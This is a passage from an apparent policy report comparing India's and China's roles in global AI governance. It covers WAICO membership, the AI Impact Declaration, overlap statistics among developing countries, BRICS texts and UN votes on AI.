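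Members will also fund the organisation through annual contributions. The Council will set these using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has a special class for the least developed countries. The Council can also consider what each member can afford. WAICO may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves, and may earn revenue from joint projects.

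China's most valuable offer may be its companies' open-weight models, which a government can use without joining any organization, as long as it has the hardware and Beijing does not restrict future releases. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third on one index in August, behind two American models that nobody can download. Kimi K3 also costs much less to run than the leading American models.

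India's offer is less clear. Before the summit, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN said that India planned to present a draft charter for a UN-supported network of AI centres of excellence and expected to announce "some resource commitments". The declaration contains neither. Instead, the participants took note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for access to basic AI resources, and of a platform for copying successful uses of AI between countries. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of safety tools and benchmarks. A government could save effort by reusing a tested farming tool or a benchmark, but it would still have to find its own computers.

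Indian officials also promote a method called digital public infrastructure, in which the state builds an open platform for identity or payments and private companies build services on top. Mishra describes this as a "third way" between American reliance on markets and Chinese reliance on the state, but doubts that it is as independent as it looks. Google and Walmart are the leading companies in India's payments system, and foreign cloud companies run much of the underlying infrastructure.

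Money limits what India can contribute. The government spent 3.79 billion (19%) of the 20 billion rupees set aside for AI in the financial year that ended in March 2026, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World. A partner should probably ask about this slow domestic spending, though it does not prove that India would fail to deliver abroad.

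Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the General Assembly that developing countries must become "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). This is a harder test for both India and China, because training, cheap models and libraries of tools help a country use AI but do much less to give it a share in owning or designing future systems.

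### The declaration and the WAICO agreement

The two texts overlap in their aims and differ most in the machinery they set up.

| Issue | AI Impact Declaration | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Participants cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". | Members respect national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations, and follow the UN Charter. |
| Safety | Participants recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and technical solutions. | Members aim to tackle AI risks together and promote safe, trustworthy AI. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. |
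| Access | Participants take note of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources. | Members plan a platform to match supply with demand, and cooperate on skills and open-source software. |
| Legal force | None. | A treaty that takes effect after three ratifications. Members can leave with at least a year's notice. |
| Decisions | No standing body. Each government decides for itself. | A Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote. |

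The difference in legal force has limited practical effect. WAICO's members must pay their contributions, but the agreement does not require them to test models or share chips, and its purposes are so broad that a government could hardly violate them.

The voting rule matters more. A quorum is two-thirds of the members, and decisions need two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 29 original signatories ratify, 20 make a quorum, and 14 can carry a decision if all 20 vote. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) China could lose such a vote, but few members are likely to try to outvote the country that hosts the secretariat and supplies much of the technology. India would be in a worse position in this organization than in BRICS, where it has a veto.

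WAICO could also start very small. After three ratifications, two members would form a quorum, and Magliveras worries that the organisation would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. The declaration does not carry this risk because it created no decision-making body.

WAICO's members are states. Companies may fund it with the Council's approval, but Magliveras describes no seat for them or for campaigners. India's declaration favours a "multistakeholder approach", in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. This is a difference of principle, though India applied its approach unevenly. Mishra reports criticism that civil society groups had no platform in New Delhi to match the closed government meetings and the invitation-only sessions for chief executives.

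### Where the two governments are close

Some of the Indian and Chinese passages are hard to tell apart without the speaker's name. Jaishankar defended each nation's right to shape its own AI, and China had made respect for sovereignty a principle three years earlier. Jaishankar also asked countries to give more weight to one another's cultures and traditions, and Xi said that AI should not wear away the diversity of civilisations.

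India and China also share a complaint about unequal access. Xi wants to prevent a "new historical injustice" in AI. Jaishankar told a meeting of developing countries in New York that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Neither country rejects the UN. In *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, George (2025), an Indian diplomat, asked the Security Council for governance that deals with risks, builds trust and makes the benefits accessible to all. That request does not conflict with China's Action Plan.

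China also endorsed India's declaration, but so did the United States, which rejects most of what China says about global governance. All three could accept the text because India left out whatever they disagree about, so their endorsements don't show broader agreement.

Business decisions are better evidence of closeness between India and China, because mistakes cost companies money. According to India's World, some Indian start-ups build their products on American models and then switch to Chinese open-weight models to save on running costs. In January 2025, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers. Officials who distrust a Chinese app may still accept a Chinese model that runs in India, because users' data can then stay in the country.

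### Sovereignty, trust and Washington

India and China both invoke sovereignty, but they have different fears. China mainly objects to American restrictions on its access to chips. India worries about relying on any foreign supplier, especially a Chinese one. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, points out in India's World that a foreign government, whether American or Chinese, can cut off access to its models overnight.

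In his speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a principle that would cause friction between India and China if anyone applied it. When India banned Chinese apps in 2020, China's embassy in New Delhi accused it of abusing national security exceptions. India saw the ban as an exercise of the sovereignty that both governments praise. If WAICO turned Xi's principle into a rule, India would have to defend its app ban against it or stay outside the organization, whereas a member with no such ban could accept the rule without facing that choice.

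India and China also differ on state control, though less than many Western accounts suggest. Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench the state's power and wants the world's rules to resemble its own. He warns that a Chinese company's language model might censor talk of the right to protest wherever people use it. But he also lists India among the democracies that increasingly shut down the internet and block content. Both states restrict speech online, but China does so far more thoroughly and builds the restrictions into its approval of AI services.

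Relations with the United States divide India and China most clearly. During its AI summit, India joined Pax Silica, which aims to reduce China's hold on critical minerals. Mishra thinks this damaged India's claim to offer an alternative to the United States and China. Mishra compares India with Brazil, which also wants to lead the Global South and signed an agreement with India at the summit. Brazil wants clear legal obligations for large technology companies, while India treats the same companies as essential infrastructure. India's position on these companies is closer to that of the United States than to Brazil's, and this disagreement with Brazil has little to do with China.

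### Which disagreements are about leadership

Some of the competition between India and China would continue even if they had the same policy. A paper from India's Permanent Mission lists keeping the country's place as "a leading voice of the Global South" among its official priorities for the current General Assembly session. Xi presents WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South. Both governments offer training and want to spread useful applications, so they could in principle run a joint programme. They have separate ones mainly because each wants the credit and the relationships that come with it.

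WAICO could divide India and China on substance because its members plan to align their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, while Jaishankar wants each country to set its own. Technical standards also determine which products are compatible. In July, China launched an initiative on how AI agents from different makers should connect to and trust one another. If WAICO's members adopted a Chinese protocol for this, an Indian company would have to rebuild its agent to match before selling it to a Kenyan bank. MP-IDSA, a think tank funded by India's defence ministry, warns that the founders of such an institution can shape the norms and definitions that later negotiations start from. But it also reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines bought Chinese digital technology without copying China's rules, so this influence is not automatic.

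India has joined Chinese-hosted institutions before. It is a founding member of the New Development Bank in Shanghai, where the five original BRICS countries hold equal shares and an Indian banker, K. V. Kamath, served as the first president. It is also the second-largest shareholder in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing. But India had a large stake in both banks from the start, and it joined them before the deaths at Galwan. China has not offered India a similar stake in WAICO, so it is unclear whether the size of its stake or the deaths at Galwan matter more to India.

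## Do smaller states have to choose between Indian and Chinese groupings?

Smaller states can take part in both groupings, and many do. By early August 2026, 37 states had signed the agreement founding China's WAICO, and 19 of them, including China, had also endorsed India's AI Impact Declaration. South Asia looks like an exception, since six of its eight countries endorsed India's text and did not join WAICO, while Pakistan did the reverse.

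### Who joined WAICO

Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

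Eight more states signed two weeks later, Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam the next day. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, reports that Brunei and Togo sent ministers. The other six used diplomats already posted to Beijing, so signing took them little effort.

That brought the number of signatories to 37. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these states cover nearly half of the world's land and population, though China alone accounts for well over a third of their combined population. By mid-August there were 38 signatories. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the same number and invited more countries to join, according to Xinhua. He did not name the newest signatory. WAICO gained eight signatories in its first few weeks and only one in the three months after that.

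These states have signed the agreement but are not yet members. It takes effect after three states ratify it. China was the first to do so, by a decision of its legislature on 6 November.

### Who endorsed the declaration

India's list has 89 entries. Two are international organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which is a UN agency. AI Impact Summit names the other 87, which are all UN member states.

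The list has probably grown since February. The June figure was 91 countries, which means that two countries had joined if it included the two organisations, or four if it did not. *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), on the Indian government's Digital India site, announces new endorsers in its headline but gives no names or total. The comparison below uses the 87 named countries and the 37 named WAICO signatories.

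Neither sponsor's text contains an obvious barrier to joining the other's grouping. The participants in New Delhi promised to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives". WAICO is open to any state, according to SESEC, whose summary of the agreement mentions no rule against belonging to other groupings. Its Council can also admit non-members as observers.

### The overlap between the two lists

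The table sorts the 37 WAICO signatories by whether they also appear on India's list. It follows SESEC in placing Russia in Asia.

| Region | Signed with WAICO and endorsed India's declaration | Signed with WAICO only |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Oman, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal, Tanzania | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho, South Africa, Sudan, Togo, Zambia |
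| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba | Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Serbia | Belarus, Georgia |
| Total | 19 | 18 |

The 87 endorsers make up 45% of the UN's 193 members, so a random group of 37 states would include about 17 of them. The actual overlap is 19, and chance alone would produce an overlap at least that large about a quarter of the time. If governments had to choose between the two groupings, the overlap should be far below 17.

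The missing names could hardly reverse this result, because new names can only add to the overlap. If four more WAICO signatories had endorsed the declaration, and the unnamed 38th signatory had too, the overlap would be 24 out of 38.

A count of all UN members is still a poor test of what developing countries do, because more than half of the endorsers are outside the G77. Most of those are European or other rich states, such as Germany and Canada, that were never likely to join WAICO. Including them raises the expected overlap but adds no evidence about the Global South.

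Excluding India and China, about 130 G77 members belong to the UN. Of these, 37 endorsed India's declaration in February, and 13 of the 37 (35%) had signed with WAICO, China's organisation, by August. Of the 94 or so that had not endorsed it, 16 (17%) signed with WAICO. Developing countries that endorsed India's declaration were about twice as likely to sign with WAICO as those that had not.

Chance would put about eight of these countries on both lists. If each government decided independently, 13 or more would appear on both only about one time in 40. Governments often copy their neighbours, so the evidence is weaker than those odds imply, but it still suggests that countries on one list are more likely to be on the other, rather than less. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, developing countries outside the G77, are also on both lists. Including them raises the overlap from 13 of 29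 WAICO signatories to 16 of 32.

The most likely reason is that some governments are more active in AI diplomacy. A ministry with an AI office and a travel budget can send someone to New Delhi in February and to Shanghai in July, while a ministry without them may miss both. About 78 of the 130 developing countries, or 60%, have joined neither grouping, including Nigeria and Barbados, which took opposite sides on frontier risk at the UN. The rivalry has therefore not sorted developing countries into two camps.

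### How much an endorsement proves

Endorsing the declaration required almost nothing of a government, while WAICO's members will have to pay annual contributions. The overlap therefore shows that a state can support India's text and still join WAICO, but not whether it would also pay for membership in an Indian organisation. No government has faced that decision, because India has not founded a comparable organisation for AI.

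The order of events also made the choice easy. Countries endorsed India's text five months before WAICO existed, and China endorsed it too, so Laos or Zambia could hardly have offended Beijing by doing the same. India could more easily have pressed countries to choose, by discouraging its friends from joining WAICO, which it had avoided itself. But 13 of the developing countries that had endorsed India's text joined WAICO.

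Smaller states would face a harder choice if India turned one of the declaration's voluntary platforms into an organisation with members and fees. Their finance ministries might then refuse to pay for both that organisation and WAICO, even if neither India nor China objected to dual membership. WAICO's openness is also untested. SESEC does not settle whether that openness will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese standards in practice.

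The US government comes closest to demanding that countries choose. In August, Stanciuc reported that it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps. India's declaration was not part of that choice.

### Why India stayed out

News coverage contains no official explanation for India's absence from WAICO, though one may exist in a ministry briefing or an answer to parliament. By contrast, when India stayed away from China's Belt and Road Forum in 2017, its foreign ministry publicly objected that one of the initiative's main routes crossed territory in Kashmir that India claims.

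India has given no official reason for declining, so commentators have had to guess. In an opinion article in The Week, a fellow at an Indian policy institute suggests that India declined "possibly due to security concerns". India does distrust Chinese technology, as its app bans show. But under an agreement that does not require members to share data or buy Chinese products, India could still refuse most things that would put its security at risk.

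The same author thinks India may be uncomfortable because WAICO presents itself as an alternative to Western frameworks, and joining could complicate India's other partnerships. This is plausible, since India had joined the American-led Pax Silica five months earlier. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica.

Leadership may explain more of India's absence from WAICO. India had just presented itself as the developing world's host on AI and was about to chair a BRICS summit. In WAICO it would have been one signatory among dozens, without the veto it has in BRICS. Pakistan was also a founder, but that alone would probably not have kept India away, since both countries belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group that China helped to found.

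Joining a treaty organisation under Chinese leadership would be a much larger step for India than endorsing India's voluntary declaration was for China. China lost nothing by endorsing a text that the United States had also accepted. The equivalent step for India would be to endorse a voluntary Chinese text, so India's decision to stay out of China's organisation doesn't show that China is the more open of the two.

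India may still deal with WAICO indirectly. According to The Week, Xi indicated that the organisation would work with six regional and global groupings, including BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. India belongs to both. The author worries that India will have less influence in BRICS now that so many of its partners are members of WAICO.

### The missing BRICS members

Seven of the 11 BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Iran signed later, so counts from July show six. India, Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among the named signatories, and all four endorsed India's declaration. Some counts of BRICS leave out Saudi Arabia because its membership has been unclear.

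India could have persuaded the other three to stay out of WAICO, but the Gulf states' absence has simpler explanations. Analysts at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, think WAICO attracts states mainly because it might give them AI capabilities. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pay for these themselves, and both depend on American chips for their largest AI projects. They could lose more by annoying Washington than they are likely to gain from WAICO. Egypt's absence is harder to explain because the country has far less money than the Gulf states and could use the training. But it also receives large amounts of American military aid.

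The list of signatories to the WAICO agreement also counts against Indian influence, because if India was asking its friends to stay out, it failed with some of the closest. Russia, which has supplied India with weapons for decades, signed, as did Vietnam and Oman, which have close defence ties with India. Vietnam's own maritime dispute with China would have given it a good excuse to stay away.

South Africa belongs to WAICO but is the only one of the 11 BRICS members missing from India's list of the declaration's endorsers. Loyalty to China can't explain its absence, because China endorsed the declaration. South Africa later signed the Call for Control, so it might have found the declaration too weak on safety, but it might equally have been late with the paperwork.

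### Is South Asia the exception?

South Asia comes closest to a split into two camps. The eight countries here are the members of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, the region's main intergovernmental group.

| Country | Endorsed India's declaration | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | No | No |
| Bangladesh | Yes | Decided to become an observer |
| Bhutan | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | No |
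| Maldives | Yes | No |
| Nepal | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | No | Founding signatory |
| Sri Lanka | Yes | No |

Pakistan would have had good reasons to join a Chinese organisation whatever the subject. It has been one of China's closest partners for decades, and it fought a brief conflict with India in May 2025. Pakistan presented its membership as help for developing countries generally. When its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, signed in Shanghai, it promised to support cooperation on AI across the Global South and backed efforts to close the global divide, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026).

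None of the five smaller neighbours that endorsed India's text (Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka) became a full signatory. This is not surprising compared with the G77 as a whole. Only about 22% of its members other than India and China signed, so a random group of five would include no signatories more than a quarter of the time.

South Asian countries were less likely to sign than others in China's neighbourhood. Seven of the 11 ASEAN members and four of the five Central Asian states signed. At those rates, three or four of the five South Asian countries would have signed too. India's influence is an obvious possible explanation for the shortfall.

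Size may also explain why Bhutan and the Maldives are not on the list of 37. Each has fewer than a million people, and only two states that small, Brunei and Dominica, are on the list. A state with a tiny foreign ministry has to be careful about how many organisations it joins. Bhutan also has no diplomatic relations with China, so it would be an unlikely founder of a Chinese organisation. It lacks those relations partly because it has long depended on India, so Indian influence may help explain Bhutan's absence, but through an older policy unrelated to AI.

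Bangladesh has moved towards WAICO since the first signatures. On 1 August, its foreign ministry announced that it would join "initially as an observer", according to BSS's *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026). This wording leaves full membership open. WAICO's Council grants observer status and can't begin work until the agreement takes effect, so the announcement was probably a statement of intent. Even so, it is some evidence against the idea that India keeps its neighbours out of China's organisation, because Bangladesh had endorsed India's declaration in February.

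It is unclear why Bangladesh stopped short of full membership. It may have feared India's reaction. But on the day of the announcement, the American envoy Sergio Gor met Prime Minister Tarique Rahman and called on Bangladesh to join Pax Silica, according to The Pioneer's *Gor calls on Bangladesh PM to join Pax Silica initiative* (2026). The Dhaka newspaper Manab Zamin reports a softer version, in which Gor said Bangladesh might get the chance to become a partner in future. At the same meeting, Rahman asked for more American investment in information technology, and a delegation from about 25 American companies was due the following week.

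Bangladesh thus had immediate reasons to avoid upsetting Washington. Manab Zamin describes the episode as Washington and Beijing courting Bangladesh in parallel. Prokerala's *Pax Silica offers opportunity but raises questions for Bangladesh* (2026) reports that a September analysis in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, also placed Bangladesh between an American and a Chinese technology system. The analysis mentions India only as a member of Pax Silica. American and Indian influence are therefore hard to separate, since a Bangladesh that moved closer to Washington on AI would also move closer to India.

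Nepal and Sri Lanka are the best remaining possible examples of Indian influence. Both are large enough to join WAICO and have taken Chinese loans and infrastructure, but news coverage shows no decision by either. They may be waiting to see whether WAICO delivers anything. CEIAS suspects that WAICO mostly gathers AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. If so, Nepal and Sri Lanka could keep working with China directly and lose little by staying out.

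Indian pressure on a neighbour sometimes becomes public. In August 2022, Sri Lanka asked China to postpone a research ship's visit to Hambantota after India raised security concerns, and then let the ship dock a few days late. No similar pressure over WAICO has become public, but India may have objected in private, or its neighbours may have guessed its wishes and acted on them.

The region is most unusual in its support for India's declaration, which all five smaller neighbours endorsed, compared with 28% of the G77 as a whole. India probably does have a strong influence on these countries when it hosts a summit, understandably, since it is next door and the text is voluntary. But one sponsor's strong influence need not exclude the other. In Central Asia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan all endorsed India's text and then signed China's agreement.

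## What survives when India and China must agree on one text?

India and China can each offer smaller states a separate text, but in BRICS they have to approve the same one. There they have agreed to demand wider access to AI, support safety in general terms, and politely praise both countries' conferences. Little of this would help a government decide what to do about a dangerous model.

### How consensus hides a disagreement

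BRICS decides by consensus, so any of its 11 members can reject a clause when officials negotiate the declaration before the leaders meet. The others must then soften the clause, drop it or risk having no declaration, which would embarrass the host. The only sign of a dispute between India and China may therefore be a sentence missing from the declaration.

Suppose South Africa drafts a sentence asking for mandatory tests of frontier models by outside evaluators. India prefers voluntary measures and strikes out "mandatory". China doesn't want foreigners in its laboratories and strikes out "outside". The members end up supporting tests without specifying whether they are required or who should run them. The text is vague even though neither country was acting against the other.

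Size has a similar effect. If each member independently has a one-in-ten chance of rejecting a clause, the clause survives 59% of the time in a group of five and 31% of the time in a group of 11. Even if India and China never objected, it would survive only 39% of the time in the group of 11. The one-in-ten chance is invented, but the example shows why a vague BRICS text isn't by itself evidence of rivalry.

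Consensus can also add lines to a text, since a government may accept praise for another's project in return for praise of its own. The verbs in these lines indicate how much support leaders are giving, from "welcome," which expresses approval, to "note," which only acknowledges that the project exists.

### What BRICS has agreed on AI

Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025, and in July the BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro, the group's most detailed position on the subject. The leaders wanted people to keep final authority over AI systems and developers to design systems that can detect misuse such as fraud and computer attacks. They asked for independent audits, but only to deal with bias.

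The leaders also called for prudence about artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They said they worried that a few actors would control it and make other countries dependent on them. They did not mention that people might lose control of it. Countries were to address immediate and long-term risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which leaves each government to decide what that requires.

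They went further on access, backing cooperation on "critical components", which presumably include chips, and the removal of barriers to financing AI research. They also encouraged open-source development and small, specialised open models. But they expected countries to close gaps in infrastructure through domestic measures and development banks, and no member promised money.

The leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance and warned that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs". Less than three weeks later, China proposed WAICO. In *PM's statement during the BRICS session*, Modi (2025) called the AI statement "a positive step" and invited the other leaders to India's AI summit. Both governments thus accepted a warning against duplication while preparing processes of their own.

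In September 2025, the BRICS foreign ministers, chaired by India, recommitted to carrying out the leaders' decisions, including the AI statement, according to their joint media statement (BRICS, 2025).

When the foreign ministers met again in May 2026, they disagreed over the Middle East. *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (Backer, 2026) reproduces the document India issued. Its footnotes record a member's reservations about the paragraphs on Gaza and the Red Sea, but no reservations about AI.

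The ministers' 2026 passage on AI is a single paragraph, so it is fairer to compare it with the AI paragraph in the leaders' main declaration than with their long 2025 statement. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders wanted AI governance "with the United Nations at its core" and capacity-building for developing countries. The ministers' paragraph contains neither. Elsewhere in the document, the ministers supported the UN's central role in international affairs and promised to implement the 2025 statement, so they did not formally abandon anything.

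Much of the new wording came from India's agenda. The ministers listed accessible AI resources, energy efficiency, AI for science, trustworthy technology, and "economic growth and social good", which are themes of the AI Impact Declaration. They congratulated India on its summit and acknowledged the contribution of China's annual AI conference in Shanghai.

BRICS leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). They called for international cooperation on making AI accessible, safe, secure, inclusive and reliable, according to a summary of a Japan Times report (BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform, *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*). The ministers had used nearly the same list in May.

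| Issue | Leaders' AI statement, July 2025 | Foreign ministers' AI paragraph, May 2026 | BRICS New Delhi Declaration, September 2026, as summarised in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Human oversight, protection against misuse, audits for bias, prudence about artificial general intelligence | Safety, security and reliability, and reducing potential risks | Cooperation on safety, security and reliability |
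| Compute | Cooperation on access to critical components | More accessible AI resources | Cooperation on accessibility |
| Open-source models | Encouragement for open-source development and open models | No mention | No explicit endorsement of Xi's proposed community |
| The UN's role | The UN at the centre, with no duplication | No mention | A central role in the international system as a whole |
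| Funding | Fewer barriers to finance, and a role for development banks | No mention | No mention of money for AI |

The September column is the least certain, because editors choose what to summarise. People's Daily (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, included the leaders' praise for the Shanghai conference in its abridged text but did not mention India's summit. In May, the passage on AI in the Indian broadcaster NDTV's report (2026) mentioned India's summit but not the Shanghai conference, although the ministers had named both. A project's absence from a summary may therefore reflect the editor's choice more than the declaration's content.

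Scientists from BRICS countries went further on compute than the ministers did. Their academies met in June 2026 to discuss a draft declaration on AI and reached a consensus on shared computing infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026 on AI for sustainable development* (2026). The *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), published by India's national science academy (INSA), presents the concentration of AI in a few countries and firms as a cause of the digital divide.

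The BRICS New Development Bank, in which India and China hold equal shares, could fund such machines. The foreign ministers praised its infrastructure lending in May but did not connect it to AI. A loan for a shared computing centre would not require either country to join an organisation led by the other, though they would still have to agree on where to put the centre and whose chips to buy.

In October, representatives of the BRICS parliaments supported fair access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

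### Xi's offers in New Delhi

On 13 September, the day after the leaders adopted the declaration, Xi proposed five initiatives to them. He began with an open-source AI community, according to *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026). The others covered trade and investment, a digital cloud platform, smart factories and training for engineers.

*AI To Smart Manufacturing* (2026), citing a post by Xu Feihong of the Chinese embassy in India, reports that China would lead the AI community and support cooperation on building and using large language models, with specialised seminars and training courses. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) calls it a "zone" rather than a community. Neither name makes clear who would choose the models or pay for the computers that run them.

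Xi also invited BRICS members to join WAICO. China presented open-source AI as an alternative to closed American models and criticised countries that use blacklists and technology controls to disrupt supply chains. According to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform, the declaration did not explicitly endorse Xi's AI proposals.

India had not responded to the open-source offer by that Sunday, according to Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026). It had no obvious objection in principle, since participants at its own summit had noted the potential of open-source approaches, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative*. If India disliked the proposal, it was more likely because China would lead the community.

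A member might also have doubted that the community would stay open. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, reports that Beijing was considering restrictions on its own models at the time. Official Chinese commentary also favoured limiting access to the most powerful features. Such limits may be sensible for safety, but a community built around Chinese models would be worth less to its members if China held back the best ones.

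### Did India's chairmanship keep the proposals out?

India's role as chair probably mattered less than it seems. The chair writes the first draft, runs the negotiations and decides how much time each subject gets, but India could have vetoed an endorsement of WAICO even without the chair. Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which also had not joined WAICO, could have done the same.

The open-source AI community may be missing because Xi presented it a day after the leaders had finished the text, but China could have submitted it earlier. Governments usually circulate proposals well before a summit, and China had done so with at least one. According to People's Daily, the leaders noted a Chinese suggestion for a BRICS network for digital cooperation, including an information portal. The next day, Xi proposed a digital cloud platform that sounds closely related. Either China saved the AI community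 for Xi's speech, or it tried to include it and the other members refused.

The leaders praised the Shanghai conference, but the declaration did not explicitly endorse WAICO, the organisation that China had founded around it. WAICO had existed for two months by then, so timing can't explain the omission. Unlike the praise, which committed nobody, an endorsement would have put pressure on four members to join. The omission is the strongest evidence in the declaration for the claim that India–China rivalry weakens joint texts, but it is still weak evidence, because BRICS does not publish its drafts and three other governments had reasons to object.

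People's Daily reports that, with India as chair, the leaders also praised China's biodiversity fund and its removal of tariffs for 53 African countries. India seems to have tolerated credit for Chinese projects that did not compete with its own claim to lead on AI.

The chair's influence is clearer in what the texts emphasise. Brazil put the UN at the centre of the AI paragraph in 2025, and in May 2026 the paragraph followed the themes of India's summit. China takes the chair in 2027, and the other leaders have promised it full support. The BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform expects China to return to AI governance, and reports that Chinese state media have suggested AI, the digital economy and green development as priorities.

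As chair, China can put WAICO and the open-source community into the first draft. India would then have to ask to have them removed in front of nine other governments, six of which have signed the WAICO agreement. That is more awkward than keeping them out of its own draft, but India could still veto them. A likely compromise is wording that lets interested members go ahead without the rest. The leaders did something similar for undersea cables in September, when they supported cooperation "on a voluntary basis" in line with each country's priorities.

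China could also proceed without a BRICS decision. The Shanghai government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) describes an existing China-BRICS AI centre, which launched a committee of companies in July 2025 and issued guidance for AI firms that want to expand abroad. China could run the open-source community through that centre and invite anyone interested. India's veto would deny the community BRICS approval but would not stop people from using it.

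### South Africa's proposal

South Africa, rather than India or China, made the most specific proposal on AI safety at the summit. Its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, wanted BRICS to establish an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). He also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents and safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable, alongside investment in developing countries' own AI.

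Ramaphosa's proposal goes well beyond the 2025 statement, which limited independent audits to bias and did not provide for incident reporting. The proposal also addresses part of Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping, because poorer countries would gain capacity while accepting the rules.

The September summaries from People's Daily and Xinhua do not mention the proposal. Like Xi's, it may have come too late for the declaration. If South Africa submits it again, the 2027 summit will be a good test of the claim that India–China rivalry divides the Global South, because the other members will have had months to consider it. India might object to mandatory reporting and China to outside evaluation, for the same reasons that shape how each treats its own companies. The rivalry would be to blame only if one of them opposed the mechanism because the other would host it or get the credit.

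### What happened at the UN

Any member of the UN General Assembly can ask for a vote, and a majority can pass most resolutions, so neither India nor China can block a text alone. When the Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, that means no government objected strongly enough to demand one.

The UN General Assembly adopted both of its main AI resolutions in 2024 by consensus. In March, the United States led a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July, China led a resolution on building AI capacity, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors. India joined the consensus on both resolutions but led neither.

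India and China then supported the same practical step. In their July 2025 statement, the BRICS leaders promised to help set up a UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. Seven weeks later, the Assembly created both, again without a vote, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts, and no more than two may share a nationality. They assess research on AI's opportunities and risks but do not prescribe policy.

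This is a real common position, though governments gave up little to reach it, since the Panel cannot inspect laboratories and the Dialogue cannot bind governments. But poorer countries that can't afford their own evaluators now have a shared source of scientific advice on AI.

In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. China voted in favour, and India neither opposed the appointments nor abstained. Paraguay and Tunisia are G77 members, so the group was not unanimous, but neither country was following India or China.

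India and China voted differently in November 2023, when a General Assembly committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. India voted against it, arguing that an existing forum on conventional weapons should deal with the subject, and China abstained. Nearly every other developing country supported the resolution. The arguments for a joint position on weapons differ from those for testing frontier models, but the vote shows that the two largest developing countries can disagree openly without splitting the rest.

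The G77 usually hides its internal disagreements because its members negotiate a single statement, which the country in the chair reads out for all of them. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, the group adopted a declaration on science and technology in which it asked for technology transfer and a narrower digital divide. Both are also common demands in discussions of AI.

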